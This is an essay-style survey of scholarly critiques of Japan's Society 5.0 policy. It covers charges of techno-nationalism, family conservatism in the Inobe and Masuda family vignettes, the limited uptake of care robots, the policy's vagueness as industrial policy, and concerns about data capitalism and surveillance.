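# Scholarly critiques of Japan's Society 5.0 as vague techno-nationalism and industrial policy

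## What Society 5.0 is and the case its supporters make

Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's name for a future society in which networked sensors, artificial intelligence (AI) and robots raise economic growth and ease social problems such as population ageing. The government introduced the name in January 2016, in a five-year plan for science and technology, and has since used it in growth strategies, white papers and diplomacy. The number comes from an account of history in which this society follows hunter-gatherer, agrarian, industrial and information societies. The 2016 plan also calls it the "super smart society". Supporters see it as a turn away from technology for its own sake and towards what people need, while some scholars regard it as an older programme of national and industrial promotion with a more appealing name.

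### From the Basic Plans to Davos

*Japan's Innovation Systems at the Crossroads*, by René Carraz and Yuko Harayama, traces Society 5.0 to a change in what the Japanese state could usefully do for industry. Carraz is an economist, and Harayama was an executive member of the government council that drafts the science plans, so theirs is partly an insider's account. While Japan was catching up with richer countries, they write, the state ran "big projects" with the large manufacturers. One, on very large integrated circuits, cost ¥130 billion between 1975 and 1985. The state paid 22 per cent of it, and the Japanese firms became world leaders. In the 1980s officials tried again with the Fifth Generation Computer Project, which was meant to produce a wholly new kind of computer and end IBM's dominance. Progress in microprocessors made the project's goals obsolete before it was finished. Japanese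 firms had reached the technological frontier, so officials no longer had a foreign leader to follow.

The Science and Technology Basic Law of 1995, part of the response, obliges the government to draw up a Basic Plan every five years. The First Plan, from 1996, put ¥17 trillion mainly into enlarging the research system. The Second put ¥24 trillion behind a vision with four priority fields (life sciences, information technology, the environment, and nanotechnology with new materials). In the Fourth, from 2011, the government began to organise the plan around problems instead of fields. The most urgent problem was recovery from that year's earthquake. So the turn towards society that Carraz and Harayama associate with Society 5.0 had begun one plan earlier.

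The Cabinet adopted the Fifth Plan on 22 January 2016, five weeks after the drafting council finished its report. The plan called for ¥26 trillion of public spending over five years, or 1 per cent of national output a year. The Japan Times (2016) pointed out in an editorial that the plan acknowledged a decline in Japan's research competence, which the newspaper blamed on the government's past mistakes.

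*The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (Government of Japan, 2016) defines the super smart society as one that supplies goods and services to the people who need them, when they need them and "in just the right amount", and that responds precisely to many kinds of social need. The plan says all kinds of people in this society can obtain good services, overcome differences of age, gender, region and language, and live vigorous and comfortable lives. (Carraz and Harayama mistakenly print "religion" for "region" when quoting this passage.) The plan uses "Society 5.0" for both the society itself and the series of initiatives that would bring it about.

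Officials now usually give a shorter definition. The Cabinet Office's *Society 5.0* says the Fifth Plan proposed "a human-centered society" that combines economic development with the solution of social problems by integrating cyberspace and physical space. The plan does include the merger of the two spaces, but its own description of the super smart society, given above, is different. In 2021 the Sixth Plan gave another definition, describing a society that is sustainable, resilient against threats, safe, and able to give each person well-being. According to the OECD (2026), the Seventh Plan, for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, shifts the emphasis from this social vision to basic research, growth and economic security.

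Shinzo Abe, the prime minister when Society 5.0 began, promoted the idea abroad. His best-known speech on it was at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2019, and JapanGov's *The World Economic Forum Annual Meeting and Other Events* (2019) prints it in full. Abe began by declaring the defeat of a "wall of Japan pessimism", the belief that a country with a shrinking and ageing population could not grow. He later brought up Society 5.0 while proposing international rules on the flow of data. He said data would replace capital as what "connects and drives everything", narrow the gap between rich and poor, and bring medicine and schooling to small villages in sub-Saharan Africa. He also said the benefits would go to individuals, not to "big, capital intensive industries". He said little about how data would do this, beyond renewing a promise to remove outdated regulations.

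### How it would work

*Society 5.0 Envisioned on the Frontispiece* (2023), from Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT), describes the mechanism of Society 5.0 as a loop. Devices in the physical world gather many kinds of data and send them to "cyberspace", which here just means computers. AI analyses the data, runs simulations, and produces predictions and decisions. These are used to change something in the physical world. Devices then collect new data on the change, and the loop repeats.

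Suppose an old woman lives alone. Under the arrangement described in the Cabinet Office's *Examples of Creating New Value in the Fields of Healthcare and Caregiving*, sensors would take readings from her body in real time. Computers would combine these with her treatment records, information from clinics and data about her surroundings, and an AI system would check the combined data for early signs of illness. Her treatment might then change, or she might get a robot that helps around the house and talks with her. Other robots would lighten her carers' work. The Cabinet Office also expects the arrangement to reduce the social costs of care and ease the staff shortage.

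Researchers from Hitachi and the University of Tokyo, who have written at length about Society 5.0, liken it to an air conditioner, which measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, and switches the airflow on or off. Power grids and railways already depend on larger versions of the same process. The researchers say the new part is joining such systems across a whole society. In their traffic example, a city that looks only at its roads may decide to build a subway. A model that also covers policing, drainage and parking might show that people drive because they feel unsafe in public, and that better security would reduce traffic for less money. The Cabinet Office goes further and envisages a "digital twin", a computer model that mirrors the real thing, for every element of society.

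The Fifth Plan is more cautious. It describes connecting everything at once as unrealistic and selects 11 systems to start with, including energy, transport, manufacturing, disaster protection, food supply and community care. A common platform with shared data formats and security technology would link these over time. The plan also warns that the more closely cyberspace and physical space merge, the more harm a cyberattack can do to people's daily lives.

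### The supporters' case

Carraz and Harayama present Society 5.0 as a move from technology-driven to "society-centred" innovation policy. The old method was to predict which technologies would matter and pay large firms to develop them. They argue that the near future is too hard to foresee for that, and that Japan should instead prepare for surprises by investing in people, opening up research, providing places to try out new ideas, and letting citizens, entrepreneurs and non-governmental organisations take part along with ministries and manufacturers. They are responding to an ageing population, a labour shortage and weak growth prospects. Their argument is reasonable given the Fifth Generation project, which went wrong because its target was too narrow, and it also offers a defence of Society 5.0's breadth.

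But their own account gives some reasons for caution. They include a former council member, and they concede that a centralised culture, with big companies and ministries at the centre of decisions, still dominates Japanese innovation. Preparation of the Fifth Plan started with brainstorming among the council's executive members, and they admit that making room for ideas from below was "a big challenge". They also say that Society 5.0 still has to be tested and developed before it becomes an operational concept. The "society-centred" part of the policy therefore remains largely an intention.

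The Hitachi and University of Tokyo researchers argue that a "people-centric" society has to balance economic growth, the solution of social problems and each person's quality of life, and they acknowledge that this is difficult. Air conditioning, for example, keeps an office comfortable but also warms the planet. People who share a room may also want different temperatures, and sensor data cannot determine whether it is fairest to average their wishes, hold a vote or let one person decide. The researchers propose that residents and other interested parties decide together what counts as a good outcome, such as how long pedestrians should wait so that cars can flow, and that AI then find the signal timings that achieve it. They concede that well-being mostly resists measurement, and they worry that people surrounded by good recommendations may stop making their own choices. Their case is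 more thoughtful than the official slogans, but it leaves the hard decisions to the consultation, and they say much less about who would run it and who would win when interests clash than about the technology.

Carin Holroyd, a political scientist at the University of Saskatchewan, stresses that Society 5.0 brings government, business and universities together to meet the "formidable economic and social challenges" facing Japan and the world. She describes it as an ambitious programme that draws on Japan's technical sophistication and its skill at bringing products to market. She also presents it as a merit that the strategy could ensure Japan's leadership in the technological revolution.

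### Social aims and national aims

The emphasis on leadership is the drafting council's own, not Holroyd's interpretation. In the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation's *Report on The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2015), the heading of the relevant section refers to a "world-leading" super smart society, and the text refers to the world's first. The final plan keeps both phrases. It also keeps the statement that Japan "needs to raise its international profile" through science and technology, while showing leadership in interests that it shares with the rest of the world. The goals in the same chapter include safety and a good quality of life for citizens, the revival of the regions, and help for developing countries.

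The social and national aims of Society 5.0 sometimes coincide. In the plan, the Government of Japan proposed to turn the falling birth rate, the ageing population, scarce energy and natural disasters "into strengths" by exporting packages of systems that had proved successful at home. A robot that helps an old woman is a service to her and, if it works, a product to sell to other ageing countries. The platform was to have distinctively Japanese features to secure an advantage. Of the 11 systems, the government made transport, energy and manufacturing the core, partly because these could improve industrial competitiveness. Community care was in the next group, for attention "as soon as possible". The government planned to use the 2020 Tokyo Olympics as a showcase.

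Later documents have a similar emphasis. MEXT's *Challenges in Realizing a Super Smart Society* (2017) is subtitled "Japan as a Global Frontrunner". According to the Japan Economic Foundation, the growth strategy that the Cabinet adopted in 2017 treats Society 5.0 as the key to medium- and long-term growth and selects five fields in which Japan has strengths, from healthy old age to financial technology. Keidanren, the federation of large Japanese firms, endorsed the idea within months of the plan. In 2018 it published its own vision, *Society 5.0*, with a foreword by its chairman, who was also executive chairman of Hitachi.

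It is easy to read too much into the plan's pursuit of national advantage. A government that asks taxpayers for ¥26 trillion will promise them some national benefit, and the drafters had reason to worry. Japanese research papers were slipping in the international rankings, and many able students were hesitating to start a doctorate. A care robot also helps its owner just as much if its maker exports it. But the drafters wrote as though the plan's social and national aims would always be compatible, and the critics examine where they may conflict.

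### The critics' terms and their charges

Techno-nationalism means treating technology as a source of national strength, standing or identity. The wish to have the world's first super smart society is a mild example. Industrial policy is state action to promote chosen industries or technologies. The integrated-circuit project of the 1970s was a clear case, and the Fifth Plan's list of technologies to strengthen, which includes robotics and sensors, is a looser one. In the social study of science, a sociotechnical imaginary is a shared, officially promoted picture of a desirable future that a country is to reach through technology. Scholars who apply the term to Society 5.0 ask who drew the picture, which people and households appear in it, and what it leads the state to fund, but they need not think the picture is false.

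Critics make three charges against Society 5.0. The first is that it combines nationalism with conservatism about the family, using technology to support an ageing nation while leaving the household, and women's place in it, much as they were. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson has argued this at length, though about Innovation 25, the 2007 policy vision of Abe's first government, which depicted family life with robots in 2025. The second is that "Society 5.0" is too vague to test, and that this vagueness benefits ministries and large firms, which can attach the name to whatever they already wanted to fund or sell. The third is that the government addresses the risks of AI weakly, and that its talk of a human-centred society, like its published AI principles, imposes few obligations on anyone.

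## Jennifer Robertson on Innovation 25 and the families imagined in technology policy

Robertson, who teaches anthropology and art history at the University of Michigan, makes the charge of nationalism and family conservatism most fully in *Robo sapiens japanicus* (2017). But the book focuses on Innovation 25, a policy nine years older than Society 5.0. Even if her criticism of Innovation 25 is right, it may not hold for Society 5.0.

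### The Inobe family

Prime Minister Abe promised Innovation 25 in a policy speech. His cabinet's *What is "Innovation 25"?* describes it as a long-term strategy for growth through medicine, engineering and information technology. Abe appointed a minister for it, Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. The proposal included an illustrated story about a day in the life of a fictional family, the Inobes, whose name is short for *inobēshon*, the Japanese version of "innovation". The story also came out as a separate book in 2007.

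In *Looking Ahead by Going Back*, a 2018 essay for the Society for East Asian Anthropology, Robertson describes the household as a married couple living with their children and parents. A humanoid housekeeper and robotic appliances take over much of the wife's housework and care of young and old. She is based at home and could keep a career by working remotely. According to an article in Animation Studies, the robot, Inobe-kun, seems designed mainly to help the mother.

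Robertson objects that housework and care remain the wife's responsibility in Innovation 25, with robots only making the work lighter. She thinks the planners assumed that a woman with robot maids and nannies would be more willing to marry, have more than 1.3 children and live with her parents and in-laws. She infers this, plausibly, from the tone of the proposal.

Robertson would therefore rename the plan "Renovation 25". In a passage that Métraux (2019) quotes in a review of *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, she writes that it offers "the renewal of old values", especially those of the patriarchal extended family and of wartime ideology. Abe's government had also spoken of renewal. The Prime Minister of Japan and His Cabinet explained at the time that innovation meant more than technical improvement and included "Reform/renewal" of social systems and institutions. This helps Robertson's case, because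 planners who had promised to reform institutions had a duty to rethink the household, and they left the family alone.

The link to wartime ideology is weaker. According to *Leonardo*'s *Review of Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, Robertson compares the Inobes with an earlier fictional household, the Yamato family, and connects the dream of a robot nation with imperial projects of the 1930s. The likeness between the two families suggests that officials used a familiar image, but it does not show that they wanted to restore the old social order.

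### Retro-tech, gender and foreigners

Robertson calls all this "retro-tech", which Wenger (2021), in *Review of Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, explains as advanced technology in the service of traditionalism. Robertson begins her explanation of retro-tech with funding, since robots are complex and expensive and their makers need the state or large companies to pay for development. She told Daniel White in an interview that robots therefore tend to reflect the conservative priorities of their funders.

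Most of the engineers are men, and Robertson says they assume that women keep house and men earn a living. They then give a humanoid robot the gender that suits its job. She adds that people who buy a Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, also tend to give it a name and a gender. This example slightly weakens her argument, because no ministry or engineer asked them to.

The nationalism concerns who should fill Japan's labor shortage. Robertson describes the country as wary of immigrants and refugees, and argues that robots allow politicians to avoid admitting them. One of her examples is the *koseki*, the household register, which only Japanese nationals can have. In 2010 Paro, a therapy robot shaped like a baby seal, received a koseki naming its inventor as its father, while many Koreans who live permanently in Japan have none. But Robertson calls Paro's register gimmicky, and the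 example proves little about policy.

University of California Press presents *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* as an ethnography and a history of what Japanese officials and academics say about humans and robots. Robertson closely reads government documents, cartoons and publicity, and adds archival work, interviews and some fieldwork. Felix Borthwick (2020), in a review of the book, counts only two sustained pieces of fieldwork, a trial of a robotic exoskeleton and a visit to a prototype robot house. He finds no central theory in the book, and he thinks Robertson treats Abe as the embodiment of a state that simply hands its wishes down. He also finds the main thesis unsurprising, since one would expect government texts to reflect dominant values. Mateja Kovacic, reviewing the book for the Anthropology Book Forum, is more impressed and considers the argument "firmly demonstrated".

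Borthwick's point about government texts does not make Robertson's reading wrong, but it limits what that reading can show. The Inobes are evidence of what officials expected the public to find attractive, but not of how any family changed. Robertson is careful to distinguish how robots are promoted from what they can do. She writes that most are still prototypes, and that companies speed up their publicity videos, sometimes by ten to thirty times, to make clumsy machines look graceful.

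### From the Inobes to the Masudas

Robertson connects her argument to Society 5.0 in the 2018 essay, where she writes that Abe renamed Innovation 25 "Innovation Japan" and, most recently, Society 5.0. This account is too simple, because Society 5.0 came from the Fifth Basic Plan, which covers a much wider field and has no family of robot owners at its centre. Evidence from the later documents is needed to show that her criticism also applies to Society 5.0.

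In *The Technological Utopia*, Anoma van der Veere (2019) examined Japanese policy papers and articles from the two largest national newspapers, the *Asahi* and the *Yomiuri*, published between June 2007 and December 2017. Van der Veere used discourse analysis, studying what the writers assume, emphasise and leave out. Two of the policy papers, Innovation 25 and MEXT's 2016 white paper on the super-smart society, deal specifically with the family and care technology.

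The white paper describes an imaginary family, the Masudas, who live in Tokyo in 2035. Their name is a partial anagram of the Japanese pronunciation of Dartmouth, the American college where artificial intelligence got its name. Masashi, the father, lives with his wife Miki, their children Ai and Theo, and Miki's father, Shun. Masashi's mother, Chie, needs nursing after an accident and lives in a home near his older brother. A robot called Gennai runs the house. It controls the lights and the bathwater, tracks where everyone is, and studies their habits to predict what they will want.

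In one scene Gennai asks Masashi what he would like for dinner, notices from the family's health data that his stomach is sensitive, and recommends fish and vegetables and a farm to buy them from. Shun wakes to see his blood pressure and heart rate projected on the ceiling. His bed adjusts itself as he turns over, and his toilet runs tests. When a friend of his who lived alone fell ill one night, the friend's bed called an ambulance. Chie attends a grandson's wedding through a robot that stands in for her. One of the men (Van der Veere seems unsure whether it is Masashi or Shun) also sends data on his behaviour to an insurance company in the hope of cheaper premiums. The text presents the arrangement as a happy one and hardly discusses who else might see the data.

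Van der Veere finds "striking similarities" with the Inobes. Both families have three generations, a father at the head and a robot that watches over everyone, and both stories quickly pass over privacy. The Inobe daughter notices surveillance all around her and concludes that nobody can argue with the extra safety.

The comparison is strongest on the mother's duties. In the story, Miki works outside the home but usually has the final say on meals, and she misses the dinner scene only because she is at work. A whole section covers her dealings with the farm, including her worries about pesticides. When she is away, the robot, not her husband Masashi, takes over planning dinner, though a story set in 2035 could easily have given him the task.

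Van der Veere goes further and says the robot is "coded female". That is doubtful, because the two robots do the same work as the mothers but their names suggest they are male. Gennai is a man's name, famous in Japan because of the eighteenth-century inventor Hiraga Gennai, and the "-kun" in Inobe-kun is an ending mostly used for boys.

Some differences, however, weaken the claim that nothing has changed since 2007. Miki has a job outside the home. The grandparent living with the family is her father rather than one of Masashi's parents, which fits a trend since the 1980s of couples living with the wife's family. Chie lives in a nursing home, and Shun's friend lived alone. Van der Veere concedes that the authors knew families were changing, but argues that they avoided the consequences by offering a device as the solution each time. The white paper is still conservative about housework, though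 less so about who lives with whom.

The Masudas are not a typical household. Van der Veere cites official figures for 2017 showing that 55.7 per cent of Japanese households were nuclear families and 34.6 per cent were people living alone. All other kinds, including three-generation households, made up under 10 per cent. But these figures count all households, including those of young single people, so they are weaker evidence of how old people live. The anthropologist Jason Danely, who studies family carers in Japan, explains in *Relatives and Robots* that most older people who need care live with the relative who mainly looks after them. The choice of family may also have an innocent explanation, since a household with three generations allows a single story to include a product for every age.

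### Watching over parents from a distance

Van der Veere's second argument is about technology that people already use. *Mimamori* means "watching over" and sounds warmer than "guarding" or "monitoring". In 2007 newspapers, it usually referred to children. The city of Iwamizawa, for instance, was introducing electronic tags that let schools tell parents by email where their children were. For old people, mimamori mostly meant visits and attention from neighbours, volunteers and local officials. From 2014, the word appears more often in articles about commercial services that use sensors in an old person's home to record movement, water and electricity use, or the opening of doors. A relative far away can then check on a phone that all is well.

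Van der Veere argues that the real customer in these articles is the adult child, who gets peace of mind without having to visit. The government presents technology as supporting the extended family, but the product makes it easier for the family to live apart. Van der Veere concludes that the technology is worsening an existing separation.

The first half of this is persuasive. A service whose selling point is that you need not go home is hard to reconcile with a picture of three generations at one table. The conclusion about cause is much weaker, because van der Veere studied texts and did not measure how often people visited their parents or how far away they lived. Families who already live apart are the obvious buyers of such a service, so the separation may explain the sensors rather than the reverse. Much of the rise in older women living alone also came before the sensors. Kenji Kushida,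 in a study of ageing, reports that 11 per cent of women over 65 lived alone in 1980, 16 per cent in 1995 and 22 per cent in 2020. The sensors may still have added to the rise, but testing this would require following families before and after they installed them.

### The robots at the Miraikan

Officials also present the future to the public at the Miraikan, the national science museum in Tokyo, which opened in 2001 as part of the First Basic Plan. Amanda Brødsgaard (2025), in *Imagining New Futures*, studied the museum's website and other online material between 2020 and 2023 and visited twice in 2023, before and after it reopened its main robot exhibition. She treats the exhibits as part of a sociotechnical imaginary and connects them to Society 5.0 because the policy depends on the public accepting robots.

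The old exhibition included extremely lifelike androids that prompted visitors to think about what it means to be human. In the new one, visitors meet small, cute companions such as LOVOT, a soft, wheeled robot with large eyes, and then walk through a model town to learn what life with robots might be like. Brødsgaard argues that this makes robots seem an inevitable part of Japan's future. She also thinks the museum relies on a popular belief that the Japanese have a special love of robots, although she knows of no quantitative study that finds a significant difference between Japanese and Western attitudes. Her conclusion is close to Robertson's. "While the technology may be new, the ideology is old," she writes, and Japan still appears as a place mainly for Japanese people with Japanese robots.

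This supports Robertson's claims about the nation more than her claims about the family. Brødsgaard says little about housework in the exhibits, and her remarks on women and birth rates come from policy documents. It is also fairly ordinary for a national museum to display its own country's robots. Brødsgaard did not study what visitors made of the exhibits, though she reports that earlier visitors mostly saw robots as convenient tools.

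### What happened in the care homes

The anthropologist James Wright spent three months with engineers on a large national care-robot project and seven months in a care home, among the robots' intended users. He published the results in 2023 as *Robots Won't Save Japan*. In his conversation with Danely, he says that Society 5.0 continues the optimistic story told in Innovation 25.

The home tried three robots: Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a robotic seal; and Pepper, a humanoid that can lead exercises. The care workers rejected Hug perhaps more firmly than the others, although more than 80 per cent of them had back pain and they still lifted residents by hand. They wanted to care with their own hands, and one said that the machine moved people "like a piece of luggage". All three robots also created work, since somebody had to clean, store, update and move them. Hundt (2024) recounts in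 *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* that the home eventually returned the robots. The staff did not object to technology in general. They kept their records on iPads, and the home later adopted robot vacuum cleaners to do a job nobody wanted.

Wright observed only one care home, which cannot represent the whole country, and he finished his doctorate in 2018, so he saw the robots of the 2010s. Wider figures are also discouraging: Marshall (2023), in a *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan*, reports that only about 10 per cent of Japan's eldercare institutions had introduced care robots, and that fewer than half of the staff there found them useful. The government had spent over $300 million on care robots by 2018, when the world market for them was worth $48 million.

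Wright's evidence complicates Robertson's. The engineers he met did not share the official dream of a robot society. They wanted to work on their own projects, and the government's pursuit of that dream funded them. This supports Borthwick's complaint that Robertson portrays the state as too unified. It also means that policymakers have not changed the family through robots, because few people use them. They have spent money on robots, though, and critics can fairly ask what else it could have bought.

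### Labour shortages and foreign workers

The main reply to Robertson is that Japan is short of workers and would want automation under any ideology. Kushida (2024) makes this case in *Japan's Aging Society as a Technological Opportunity*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The average Japanese farmer was 69.5 years old in 2021. In construction, the share of workers over 55 rose from 25 per cent in 2002 to 36 per cent in 2022. Carving a slope at an exact angle with an excavator used to take up to ten years' experience, so the manufacturer Komatsu built one that does it automatically once a beginner has placed the bucket and pressed a button. Kushida says private firms are leading this change with government support, an explanation that doesn't depend on nostalgia for the extended family.

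This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Japanese automation is mainly a nationalist fantasy. It is a weaker defence of the Inobes and the Masudas, because using an excavator to save a building firm from delays has no bearing on who should do the cooking at home. Kushida himself calls it "naïve and simplistic" to suggest that robots can look after the elderly and so solve Japan's problems.

The shortage of carers is also partly a product of policy. Wright argues, in Marshall's summary, that higher wages would attract more carers. Marshall doubts that slightly higher pay would be enough, because income tax rules discourage married women from working more than about half time. Over 60 per cent of housewives say they would like to work more but hold back because of these rules. Robertson's question about the family therefore has practical consequences, since changing the tax law might ease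 the shortage more than robots would.

Her claim about immigrants was a fair description of care work when her book came out, but it now needs qualifying. According to Marshall, 213 foreigners passed the exam to become certified care workers in 2017, compared with 65,000 Japanese. In April 2019, however, the government opened a new visa programme, which Kushida says allows about 340,000 blue-collar workers into 14 sectors, including nursing. Vogt and Koenig, who study care robots and migration, find that policymakers are trying to bring foreign carers, more women and older people, and robots into care work at the same time, and that many care facilities combine them. The Cabinet Office's basic policy for 2025 lists "harmonious coexistence with foreign nationals" among its aims, under the same heading as "an orderly society".

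So Japan has now chosen both robots and migrants, but not enough of either. Kushida cites official estimates of a current shortage of 1.2 million workers in sectors such as farming, construction and hotels, and a forecast shortage of 6.4 million across the economy by 2030. He agrees with Robertson that Japan has made a political choice to avoid large-scale immigration, and that this choice pushes it towards machines. But he treats the choice as a fact for firms to work around, while she thinks the government should have to defend it.

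## The charge that Society 5.0 is a vague name for industrial policy

The Inobes and the Masudas gave critics a specific picture to object to. Society 5.0 as a whole is harder to argue against because it is rarely clear what would count as failure. There is strong evidence that Society 5.0 is vague, but little evidence that anyone made it vague on purpose.

### How vague it is

Deguchi and colleagues (2020), researchers from Hitachi and the University of Tokyo, concede in *Solving Social Issues Through Industry–Academia Collaboration* that Society 5.0 "remains somewhat ephemeral in terms of its key ideas". The ideas they list cover most of the official definition.

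They add that people are working to develop these ideas in more detail, and give the example of rest breaks. Sensors would track how tired and how productive office workers are, and the data would show when a break would help most. Scents, vibrations or lights would then prompt workers to stop, and afterwards they would see figures on how much better they had performed. An employer could test this in a month, but it is a much smaller change than a fifth stage of human history.

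The same chapter has a better example from Kobe, where planners used Wi-Fi data and the travel diaries of people carrying GPS phones to simulate the redesign of a central district. In the simulation, making streets pedestrian-only increased the distance people walked in the centre from 433 to 541 metres, but the time they spent there by only 1.4 per cent. Shopkeepers, police and transport companies then saw these figures when they discussed the plan. This work is useful, and the city can check the forecast later, but it doesn't require a theory of five societies. The researchers also admit that "data-driven planning" is hard to define, because Japanese planners have used travel surveys since the 1960s.

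Five years later, little had changed. In the prologue to Hitachi-UTokyo Laboratory's *The Architecture of “Society 5.0”* (2025), Atsushi Deguchi compares Society 5.0 with the garden city movement, whose founder, Ebenezer Howard, offered both a vision and a method, and set up a company in 1903 to build the first garden city. Deguchi writes that Society 5.0 is only a conceptual vision, and that local governments and businesses have to work out how to achieve it. The Cabinet Office published a "reference architecture" in 2020, but he calls it very generic. The laboratory benefits from pointing out the lack of a method because it has its own to offer, but it has nothing to gain from belittling Society 5.0, so its account is hard to dismiss.

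The Cabinet's plan settled so little about what Society 5.0 meant that others have defined it as they liked. Two years after the Cabinet adopted the term, the business lobby Keidanren wrote in its 2018 vision that it had "redefined the concept of Society 5.0", which was now to be "an Imagination Society".

Officials cannot use a vision as loose as Society 5.0 to choose between two projects, because almost any project that uses sensors qualifies. Still, a vision for several decades has to leave room for surprises, and one member of the drafting council has recalled that the name was meant to express taking society as a whole to a new place. The ¥26 trillion in the Fifth Plan covered all of Japanese science, so it does not show how much Society 5.0 cost.

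### The promises of the information society

James Wright, the anthropologist who studied the care home, argues that the content of Society 5.0 is also old. In *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), he calls the talk about it a continuation, "even a rebranding", of promises that Japanese officials and companies have made about the "information society" since the end of the 1960s. He draws on *Beyond Computopia* (1988), in which the historian Tessa Morris-Suzuki examined forecasts that computers and automation would reduce manual work, shorten working hours, make creativity flourish, and solve social problems, leaving a harmonious, classless society. She expected insecure jobs, lost skills, surveillance and isolation instead, and Wright thinks she has largely been proved right.

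The close resemblance is awkward for the official history, in which the information society is stage four and Japan has already passed through it. If the harmony and shorter hours never came, officials owe the public an explanation of why the next stage will deliver them. Wright attributes the repetition to technological determinism, the belief that new machines drive social change. A government that believes this has little reason to ask why earlier machines disappointed people.

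But old promises can come true late. In 1984 Ken Sakamura of the University of Tokyo started a project called TRON, which by the end of the decade had proposed large networks of computerised objects. Cheap sensors and AI have since made such networks practical. Wright shows that officials are repeating old promises, which is a good reason to ask for evidence, but he does not show that they are wrong this time. Promises that have stayed so constant also have at least some content.

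### The comparison with Industry 4.0

Supporters say Society 5.0 differs from earlier programmes in its social purpose, and they usually make this point by comparing it with Germany's Industry 4.0.

| | Industry 4.0 | Society 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | German federal action plan, 2011 | Fifth Basic Plan, 2016 |
| Aim | "Smart factories" that produce cheaply and flexibly | Economic growth together with solutions to social problems |
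| Technologies | Sensors, AI and large data sets, linking machines to computer models | The same technologies, across the whole of society |
| Sponsors | Two federal ministries, with a working group under a former chairman of the software company SAP | The Cabinet Office and its science council, with support from Keidanren and firms such as Hitachi |
| Measure of success | Lower manufacturing costs and new products or services | How well growth and social aims balance, so that all citizens live comfortable and active lives |

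The technologies and the kinds of sponsors are the same, but the aims and measures of success differ. Nobody can measure whether a nation has balanced growth with comfort as directly as a factory manager can measure whether costs have fallen. The Hitachi and University of Tokyo researchers acknowledge this and propose some measures. So the wider purpose is the main thing in Society 5.0's favour, but it is also a large part of why Society 5.0 is vague.

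Nagasato, Yoshimura and Shinozaki (2018), in *Realizing Society 5.0*, make the comparison favourably, from the perspective of Japanese business. They write that Society 5.0 covers social and economic life as well as industry, and that business welcomes it. They also expect it to make Japan more competitive by solving social problems. Critics say the social purpose hides an industrial one, but these supporters state the industrial purpose openly and see no conflict between the two.

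Some supporters also overstate the contrast with Industry 4.0. The Hitachi and University of Tokyo researchers say that Industry 4.0 does not address effects on the public. Yet Karaarslan and Erdal Avci (2025), in *Industry-Based Society Definitions*, cite the German working group's own report for the claim that automation would give workers more flexible hours and better work-life balance.

Karaarslan and Erdal Avci accept that Society 5.0 pays more attention to social problems than earlier programmes did. They object that in its official history each new society follows a change in production, so industry defines society and people must adapt to compete. They read the Fifth Plan as treating ageing and energy shortages as problems largely because these reduce Japan's competitive advantage. They also adapt Marx's idea of commodity fetishism, in which people see the value of goods as a natural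 property and lose sight of the labour behind it. They argue that in a "data society" data takes the place of goods, and the people whose lives produce it are overlooked.

Their reading of the plan is fair but incomplete, because the plan also gives safety and quality of life as goals in their own right. The argument about capitalism is less useful here. It would apply equally to Industry 4.0, an American search engine or a supermarket loyalty card, so it does not identify a problem specific to Society 5.0.

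### How many critics there are

The broadest criticism comes from a group of Chinese urban planners, who argue that Society 5.0 is only a late stage of the information society because it changes neither the means of production nor the relations between the people involved in it. They also say that it extends Germany's model of production to daily life and government but leaves out ecology. Their first argument agrees with Wright's and is partly convincing. The claim about ecology is exaggerated, since energy is one of the plan's core systems and the Hitachi and University of Tokyo researchers write at length about cutting carbon emissions. The planners propose an ecological, intelligent and inclusive "Civilization 5.0" instead, but this is no more precise than Society 5.0.

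They searched for papers on Society 5.0 from 2016 to 2022 and found about 2,935 in English but only 27 in Chinese. They attribute the small number of Chinese papers partly to anger over Japan's wartime conduct, and say that China would never accept an ideal society proposed by Japan. Such hostility to Japan is not a criticism of Society 5.0 itself.

They also report that not much of the literature opposes Society 5.0. Two years earlier, the philosopher Glenn McLaren's *Why the Future Needs Ecological Civilization and Not Society 5.0* (2021) had likewise found "little direct criticism" and mostly supportive work. The planners nevertheless list many critics, and they cite some of them for works that are not about Society 5.0. They cite Arran Gare for a 2013 paper and Langdon Winner for an essay reprinted in 2014, both before the name existed, and Steve Taylor for an article about brain experiments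 on free will. They credit Taylor with the view that Society 5.0 is a form of brainwashing, but the sentence is McLaren's, from a passage that discusses Taylor's article. McLaren cites all three authors, and a considerable part of the planners' list consists of sources in his bibliography.

The planners' two examples of failure are fair warnings about smart cities, but they have a similar weakness because neither was a Society 5.0 project. One is the Toronto waterfront scheme that Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, abandoned in May 2020 after a dispute over privacy. The other is Songdo, an expensive new town in South Korea.

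### Who would control the data

Jack Moss raised a more practical question in a policy brief for the G20 summit in Osaka, *Society 5.0: How will Japan Approach 'Data Capitalism'* (2019). A smartwatch could call an ambulance when it detects that its owner is having a cardiac arrest, but an insurer might buy the same data and raise the owner's premium or refuse cover. Moss uses "data capitalism" for a system in which power moves to whoever can collect and interpret such data. He argues that Japan's government lacks the technology for Society 5.0 and will have to rely on private companies, most of them American, which were investing in connected devices well before 2016. The government has not explained how it would get access to what these companies own or stop them from misusing it.

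Moss was a final-year undergraduate at the University of Sheffield, and the brief is short, but Moss is one of the few writers to ask the good question of who would own the data. Deguchi and colleagues urge local governments to promptly obtain satellite images and location data from phones, but private companies hold much of this material and can set terms for it. Moss also says that the government has been "purposefully vague", but the brief gives no evidence of this, and officials may simply not have worked out an answer.

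McLaren extends Moss's point to Japanese business. Keidanren promotes Society 5.0. Hitachi makes the kinds of technology it would run on and helped found the laboratory that wrote the best-known book about it. McLaren infers that Society 5.0 will protect and strengthen corporate monopolies. McLaren then draws on Shoshana Zuboff's account of "surveillance capitalism", in which companies treat records of human behaviour as free raw material, use them to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions. McLaren finds that Society 5.0 fits all eight parts of Zuboff's definition.

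McLaren's critique gets particularly strong support from a passage in which the Hitachi and University of Tokyo researchers hope that forecasting people's feelings will help them "adopt more pleasant behaviors". McLaren sees this as a plan to modify behaviour. In context, the researchers are discussing saving energy and taking rest breaks. But the rest breaks depend on continuous monitoring of each worker's fatigue and output, which many employers would like to have for reasons other than workers' wellbeing.

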